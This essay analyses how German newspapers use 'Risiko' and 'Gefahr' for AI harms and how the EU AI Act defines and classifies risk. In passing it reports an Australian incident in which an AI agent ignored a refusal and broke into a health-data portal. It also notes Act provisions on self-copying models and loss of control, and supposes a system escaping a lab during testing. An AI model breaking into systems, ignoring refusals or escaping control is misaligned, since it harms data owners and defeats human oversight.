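*Welche Gefahren durch KI gibt es wirklich?* (Stoppel, 2026), which n-tv published on the 25th, has the widest list. Its summary applies the word "Risiken" to everything from deepfakes and cyberattacks to a "hypothetical superintelligence", and adds that it often remains unclear how large "die Gefahr" really is. Four days later the piece had the same summary under a new headline, *KI außer Kontrolle* ("AI out of control") (Stoppel, 2026), although deepfakes are usually made by people who are in control of their software.

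| Date | Outlet | Word in the headline | Words in the summary or text | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 Sept. | Ostfriesen-Zeitung (dpa) | Risiko | Gefahr, Gefahren | extinction, hacking by AI agents |
| 14 Sept. | Deutschlandfunk | neither | Gefahr, Gefahren | extinction |
| 16 Sept. | Stoppel (n-tv) | neither | Gefahren, Risiko | extinction |
| 18 Sept. | Rhein-Zeitung | Gefahren | Gefahren | extinction and "real" dangers |
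| 24 Sept. | Ostfriesen-Zeitung (dpa) | neither | Risiken, Risiko, Gefahren | extinction, hacking, privacy |
| 25 Sept. | Stoppel (n-tv) | Gefahren | Risiken, Gefahr | deepfakes to superintelligence |

Six texts from one month can't show whether Risiko or Gefahr is more common. In these texts, both words appear with extinction and with the long list, so a reader can't tell from the word which harm is meant.

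### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

The lead of the 18 September report takes up an argument that Heil had already put to von Wendt and attributed to the German columnist Sascha Lobo. The argument is that a focus on speculative future risks serves the AI companies because it draws attention away from present risks. This is a claim about both motives and effects, and either part could be true without the other.

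Von Wendt understood why people distrusted Musk or OpenAI's Sam Altman, who warn of existential risks while doing everything to bring them about. But more than 200 well-known scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, had signed the 2023 statement, and he thought it arrogant of Lobo to call such people "useful idiots". He would rather have discussed the arguments than people's motives for making them. Coxon's case also weakens the suspicion that such warnings are marketing, since people who resign from a company in protest are unlikely to be promoting it.

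The suspicion persisted in October 2026, when *Warum warnen ausgerechnet KI-Konzerne vor der Apokalypse?* (Stoppel, 2026) reported that critics saw calculation behind the warnings of the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic. By then both companies had signalled that they were willing to slow down. Slowing down would be an expensive way to divert attention, though a company can gain if its rivals have to slow down too. Daniela Gerd tom Markotten, who runs the Hasso Plattner Institute in Potsdam, told dpa that companies which believe their own warnings should open their systems to independent experts. This is a better test than guessing at motives. It would also help with present harms, because outsiders could look for bias and privacy failures in the same models.

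Experiments can test the claim about effects. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists in Zurich, published three survey experiments in 2025 with a total of 10,800 participants. They showed people news headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The headlines about catastrophic risks made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which concerned them more throughout. This is good evidence against the simplest form of the distraction argument. However, the headlines were in English, and reading a few is not the same as following the news for years.

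The experiment also measured worry, but attention can shift without any change in worry. Kettemann and Efferenn argue that talk of a "killing machine" distracts from the negotiations over autonomous weapons and hides everyday problems such as discrimination by algorithms. A reader of Der Spiegel could remain just as concerned about discrimination while learning nothing about it or the negotiations. A survey of readers also can't show how newsrooms and parliaments divide their limited space and time. The German counts for 2018 to 2021 gave little support to the fear of crowding out, but no comparable count for 2026 seems to exist.

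Some researchers have examined the assumptions behind the warnings rather than the motives. The project page for *Uncontrollable artificial intelligence* at ITAS, a technology-assessment institute in Karlsruhe, lists a 2026 review of the "tacit assumptions" underlying existential AI risks. This is closer to the discussion von Wendt asked for. If one of his assumptions is false, for example that a capable AI will pursue a fixed goal, his conclusion is weakened regardless of who profits from it.

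### What the broad word gains and loses

The Australian case is the best argument for a broad word. For the portal's operators, it was a break-in and therefore an IT security problem. For OpenAI, it was an agent that ignored a refusal, a small-scale version of what safety researchers fear. People whose health data sits behind such a portal will think of privacy. "KI-Risiko" covers all of these concerns, while a journalist who had to file the story under either "safety" or "ethics" would leave some out. The word also lets people who disagree about extinction take part in one debate, as Heil and von Wendt did once they had clarified what they were discussing.

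The drawback of using one word for both deepfakes and extinction is clearest when someone asks "wie groß ist die Gefahr?", because no single answer can cover both. Deepfakes already exist, so their risk depends on how much damage they do, whereas experts disagree even on the order of magnitude of the probability of extinction. Axios lists estimates from 99.99 percent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, down to "a lot less likely" than nuclear holocaust, by Yann LeCun, and quotes Hinton's remark that anybody who gives such a number is "just making a wild guess".

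It is equally unclear who should act. Police and online platforms can pursue the makers of deepfakes, while only governments can agree on rules for weapons. The federal IT security office told dpa that manufacturers must set narrow limits for AI agents. An appeal to "do something about KI-Risiken" addresses all of them at once. The "Risiken" in a report about AI do not always come from AI. *Müssen KI-Systeme an die kurze Leine genommen werden?*, a dpa report in the Ostfriesen-Zeitung in August 2026, included a question in its summary about the "Risiken" of over-regulation.

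The broad word is therefore adequate as the title of a list, but a writer who measures the risk, ranks it or complains that nobody takes it seriously has to name the harm. Newspaper readers cannot ask the writer which harm is meant, as Heil could ask von Wendt.

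## What Risiko means in the EU AI Act, and where press usage differs

The EU AI Act (KI-Verordnung), in force since August 2024, defines Risiko in a single line and ties most of its duties to particular uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants. Newspapers mostly group risks by outcome, such as discrimination, fraud or extinction. The two groupings overlap only partly, and some well-known "KI-Risiken" fall outside the Act.

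### A probability and a severity

Article 3 of the Act defines Risiko as the likelihood of a harm combined with its severity ("Kombination aus der Wahrscheinlichkeit des Auftretens eines Schadens und der Schwere dieses Schadens", quoted by Ukrow (2025) in *Rheinland-Pfälzische Kommentare zum Recht der Digitalisierung*).

Two examples show how much this leaves open. Suppose that in a given year, a shop's pricing software has a 50 percent chance of causing 2,000 euros of damage, and the software that controls a dam has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a billion euros of damage. Multiplying probability by damage gives 1,000 euros a year for both. Most people would still worry more about the dam, because the valley below it may never recover, while the shop can pay for the damage.

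The definition does not require multiplying probability by severity. "Kombination" would also allow a rule that puts severity first, so that any possible catastrophe counts as a high risk. Multiplying also requires a probability, which may be little more than a guess. If the true probability for the dam is between one in 10,000 and one in 100 million a year, the expected damage is between 100,000 euros and 10 euros a year. Estimates of the probability of human extinction from AI vary at least as widely, and harm to a person's rights has no obvious price in euros.

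The rest of the Act contains no formula for harm either. In the German text from the Council of the EU, Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to identify foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, estimate and evaluate them ("Abschätzung und Bewertung"), and reduce them until the remaining risk is acceptable. Providers must also consider foreseeable misuse. They must test each system against metrics and probability thresholds set in advance, which the Act requires to suit the system's purpose but gives no values for. Article 9 covers only risks that a provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, which hardly include an employer's decision to replace staff with the software.

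The European Commission has similar freedom when it considers adding a use to the high-risk list. Article 7 gives it eleven criteria, including how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it, how many people it could harm and how easily someone can reverse the result. The criteria are unweighted, so two careful officials could reach different conclusions.

The Act also uses Gefahr in both of its legal senses. Article 5 mentions a "konkrete" Gefahr to life that can justify police action, and Article 9 uses the word for a hazard that carries a residual risk.

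### The categories

Article 5 prohibits some practices outright, including manipulation that causes significant harm, social scoring that puts people at an unjustified disadvantage, predicting crimes from a person's profile alone, and inferring employees' emotions from biometric data such as their faces. Police may use live facial recognition in public places only for a few purposes, such as finding a kidnapping victim. The original bans have applied since 2 February 2025, according to the law firm CMS.

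An AI system can count as a *Hochrisiko-KI-System* (high-risk AI system) in two ways. It can be a safety component of a product that already needs an outside check under EU product law, or be such a product itself, as some medical devices are. It can also have a use listed in Annex III of the Act, which covers areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure, law enforcement and credit scoring, according to the law firm Freshfields. Providers may sell high-risk systems, but they have to manage risks, check their training data, document their work and make human oversight possible.

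An exception covers Annex III systems that pose no significant risk, for instance because they only carry out a narrow procedural task. Providers decide for themselves whether their systems qualify, but must document their reasons. The exception never applies to a system that profiles people. The size of the risk therefore matters here, but only after the intended use has put a system on the list.

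Article 50 imposes transparency duties. People must be able to tell that they are dealing with a machine, and companies must mark or disclose certain artificial content. If none of these rules apply to a system, such as an ordinary spam filter, its provider has only general duties. The provider can follow a voluntary code, and general product-safety law applies as a fallback. Companies must also support their staff in acquiring *KI-Kompetenz* (AI literacy), which the Act describes partly as awareness of the "Chancen und Risiken" of AI. Here, Risiken is closer to the broad sense than to the Article 3 definition.

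The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can perform many different tasks and which other companies build into their own products. The most capable may carry a *systemisches Risiko*. The Act defines this as a risk that is specific to highly capable models and significantly affects the EU market, because of the models' reach or foreseeable damage to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread widely along the chain of companies that use the model.

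The Act presumes that a model is capable enough to fall under these rules if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. This threshold measures computing effort, not the probability or severity of harm. Providers of such models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft and attack.

Systemisches Risiko is the Act's closest equivalent to the narrow sense of KI-Risiko, but it covers much more. Recital 110, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the front of the Act, mentions help with weapons development, models that copy themselves and problems of control, as well as discrimination and disinformation. It goes as far as chain reactions that could affect an entire city, but does not mention human extinction. A newspaper that translates "systemisches Risiko" as "danger to humanity" therefore overstates the term's meaning.

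### "Unannehmbar", "begrenzt" and "minimal"

German explanations of the Act often show a pyramid with four levels: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal risk. Even Roloff and colleagues include a figure titled "Die vier Risikostufen von KI laut KI-Verordnung" (the four risk levels of AI according to the AI Act). Article 1 of the Act lists its contents, including bans on certain practices, requirements for high-risk systems, transparency rules and rules for general-purpose models, but does not mention four risk levels.

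The Act's text supports some of the labels more than others. "Hochrisiko" is a legal category. "Unannehmbar" (unacceptable) appears in recital 179, which explains why the bans had to apply early, while recital 26 uses "inakzeptable Praktiken". Article 5 itself only calls the practices prohibited. A 2025 briefing from the Europe department of the Bundestag, the German parliament, combines the explanatory label and the legal one in the heading "Inakzeptables Risiko: Verbotene Praktiken".

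The categories "begrenzt" (limited) and "minimal" come from the European Commission's explanatory material, not from the Act itself. The Commission uses "limited risk" for systems with transparency duties and "minimal risk" for the rest. One recital mentions "limited risks" in its English version, but the phrase refers to narrow procedural tasks in the high-risk areas. A journalist who writes that the Act classifies chatbots as "begrenztes Risiko" is repeating the Commission's summary.

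A system can also fall under several sets of rules at once, although the pyramid suggests that each has exactly one level. If a company builds a recruitment chatbot on one of the most powerful language models, the model's developer has duties because of systemic risk, the company has duties because it sells a high-risk system, and applicants must be told that they are talking to a machine.

A real ladder of risk levels had already existed in Germany. In October 2019 the *Datenethikkommission* (Data Ethics Commission), a group of experts appointed by the federal government, proposed sorting algorithmic systems by their *Schädigungspotenzial*, or potential for harm. As in the later definition of Risiko, this depended on both the likelihood and the severity of harm. The scheme had five levels:

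1. Systems with little or no potential for harm need no special rules.
2. Systems with some potential for harm have duties such as transparency.
3. Systems with regular or significant potential for harm may also need approval before use.
4. Systems with serious potential for harm may also need continuous supervision by the authorities.
5. Systems with an unacceptable potential for harm face a full or partial ban.

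The European Commission mentioned this proposal in its February 2020 white paper on AI, but that does not show how much the Commission's drafters took from it. The German scheme would have set a system's level by assessing its potential for harm. The Act relies mainly on lists of uses, which are easier for a company to check but slower to change. The Commission can add uses on its own only in areas that Annex III already covers.

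### Seven "KI-Risiken" and where the Act puts them

Because the Act sorts AI systems by use, the same technology can fall into different categories. The Act imposes no special duties on image-recognition software that sorts holiday photographs. The same software becomes high-risk when a company sells it as a safety component of certain medical devices, and an employer who uses it to read the mood of staff from their faces breaks the law. A harm such as discrimination can also appear in several categories. The table shows how the Act treats seven harms that newspapers call KI-Risiken.

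| "KI-Risiko" in the press | Place in the Act | Rules apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biased hiring software | High-risk: Article 6(2) and Annex III | 2 December 2027 |
| Nudification apps | Prohibited: Article 5(1)(ba) | 2 December 2026 |
| Unlabelled deepfakes | Transparency duties: Article 50 | 2 August 2026, with a later date for some older systems |
| Help with biological weapons | Systemic risk: Articles 51 and 55 | 2 August 2025 |
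| Loss of control | Systemic risk: Articles 51 and 55 | 2 August 2025 |
| Military drones | Excluded: Article 2(3) | never |
| Job losses | No provision | never |

The press and the Act agree most closely on biased hiring software. Article 10 requires providers to examine their data for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination and to take steps against it, though these duties do not apply yet. Providers can rarely use the exception for harmless systems, because such software usually profiles applicants.

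The European Parliament and Council's *Digital-Omnibus-Verordnung zur KI* (2026), an amending law known in English as the Digital Omnibus, added the ban on nudification apps, which produce realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A parallel ban covers AI-generated child sexual abuse material. A provider breaks the rules if it sells a system made to produce such material, or if its general image generator foreseeably does so and lacks reasonable safeguards, even though the generator's intended use is innocent. Here the lawmakers started from the outcome, much as a newspaper would.

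Listing "Deepfakes" among KI-Risiken shows little about how the law treats them, because the word can mean something the Act bans, something it permits with a label, or something it leaves to the criminal courts. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-made or altered image, sound or video that resembles real people, things, places or events and would falsely appear genuine. Article 50 requires providers to mark artificial content so that software can detect it, and those who use AI professionally to disclose a deepfake, but it does not forbid making one. Generators already on the market before 2 August 2026 had until 2 December to add the marking. A private person who forges a video of a neighbour has no duty under the Act to label it, though other laws may well apply.

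The Act puts loss of control and help with biological weapons in the same category, although only the second requires a malicious user. The model's developer has to assess both risks, however customers intend to use the model. A voluntary code of practice from 2025, which developers can use to show compliance, lists both among the systemic risks to assess. The rules on systemic risk are the part of the Act closest to the concerns of AI safety researchers.

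The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, however, leaves out models that a developer uses for research, development or prototyping before release. Loss of control, unlike a biased hiring decision, can happen before a customer uses the system. A system that escapes from a laboratory during testing might therefore cause the harm the rules are meant to prevent before it counts as a general-purpose model.

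Military drones, which featured in the Spiegel cover story, are outside the Act if armed forces use them exclusively for military purposes. Article 2 also excludes defence and national security uses, no matter who makes or operates the system. These exclusions reflect the member states' power over national security and do not mean that Parliament and the Council considered the drones harmless.

Job losses could count as economic harm under a generous reading of Article 3, so calling them a Risiko is not wrong. But the Act does not require companies to prevent or estimate them. The employment entry in Annex III covers software that helps employers choose, assess or dismiss workers, and the rules for such software do not limit how many jobs a company can cut.

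### "Hochrisiko" and the most dangerous AI

The legal category "Hochrisiko-KI" (high-risk AI) includes credit-scoring software and AI in medical devices, some of which save lives. Plattform Lernende Systeme (2024), a German network of AI experts, explains the category as one that requires careful checks before and during use. It serves more to identify systems that need checking than to rank threats, but someone who has read about runaway superintelligence will naturally take the term to mean the most dangerous AI there is.

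The Digital Omnibus made this misunderstanding more likely. It appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July 2026 and took effect three days later. It left the definition of Risiko unchanged but postponed the duties for high-risk AI because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready in time. The duties for uses listed in Annex III now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products begin on 2 August 2028.

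Freshfields correctly calls this a delay to "the high-risk AI rules". The postponement affects job applicants and borrowers, among others. The rules for the most powerful models had already applied for almost a year when the Omnibus came into force. A hypothetical German headline, "EU verschiebt Regeln für Hochrisiko-KI" (EU postpones rules for high-risk AI), would be equally correct, but many readers would conclude that the EU had given the makers of those models more time. A clearer headline would name hiring and credit, though it would be a few words longer.

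The legal term is still defensible, because decisions about work, credit or schooling affect millions of people who often cannot avoid them, and errors can be hard to detect. People who work on AI ethics would call this high risk by any sensible measure. According to a document from the Council of the EU, the Act also requires the Commission to consider once a year whether Annex III and the list of bans need changing, so neither list is fixed.

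### KI-Risiken in company reports

Companies have to apply the Act, but in their annual reports they write about KI-Risiken from a different point of view. Roloff and colleagues found that 78 of the 2,657 sentences they analysed in the 2024 reports, about 3 percent, were negative. The number of positive statements tripled between 2022 and 2024. When companies did mention risks, they usually described them in abstract terms such as "attack", "failure" and "regulation".

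Under the Act, a biased hiring tool is a Risiko for the rejected applicant, but press coverage treats it as a liability problem. The coverage can also present the Act itself as a risk, because breaking it is expensive.

Roloff and colleagues compared the annual reports with surveys from earlier research, in which companies put much more emphasis on data protection, security, unclear law and a lack of resources. Low numbers in the reports therefore do not show that managers have few concerns. The differences between industries fit the legal pressure on them. Banks and insurers, which already face strict supervision and hold a lot of personal data, reported most about data protection, malicious use and organisational risks. All the reports cover years before the Act's first bans applied, so they show how companies wrote about KI-Risiken while the Act still lay mostly ahead.
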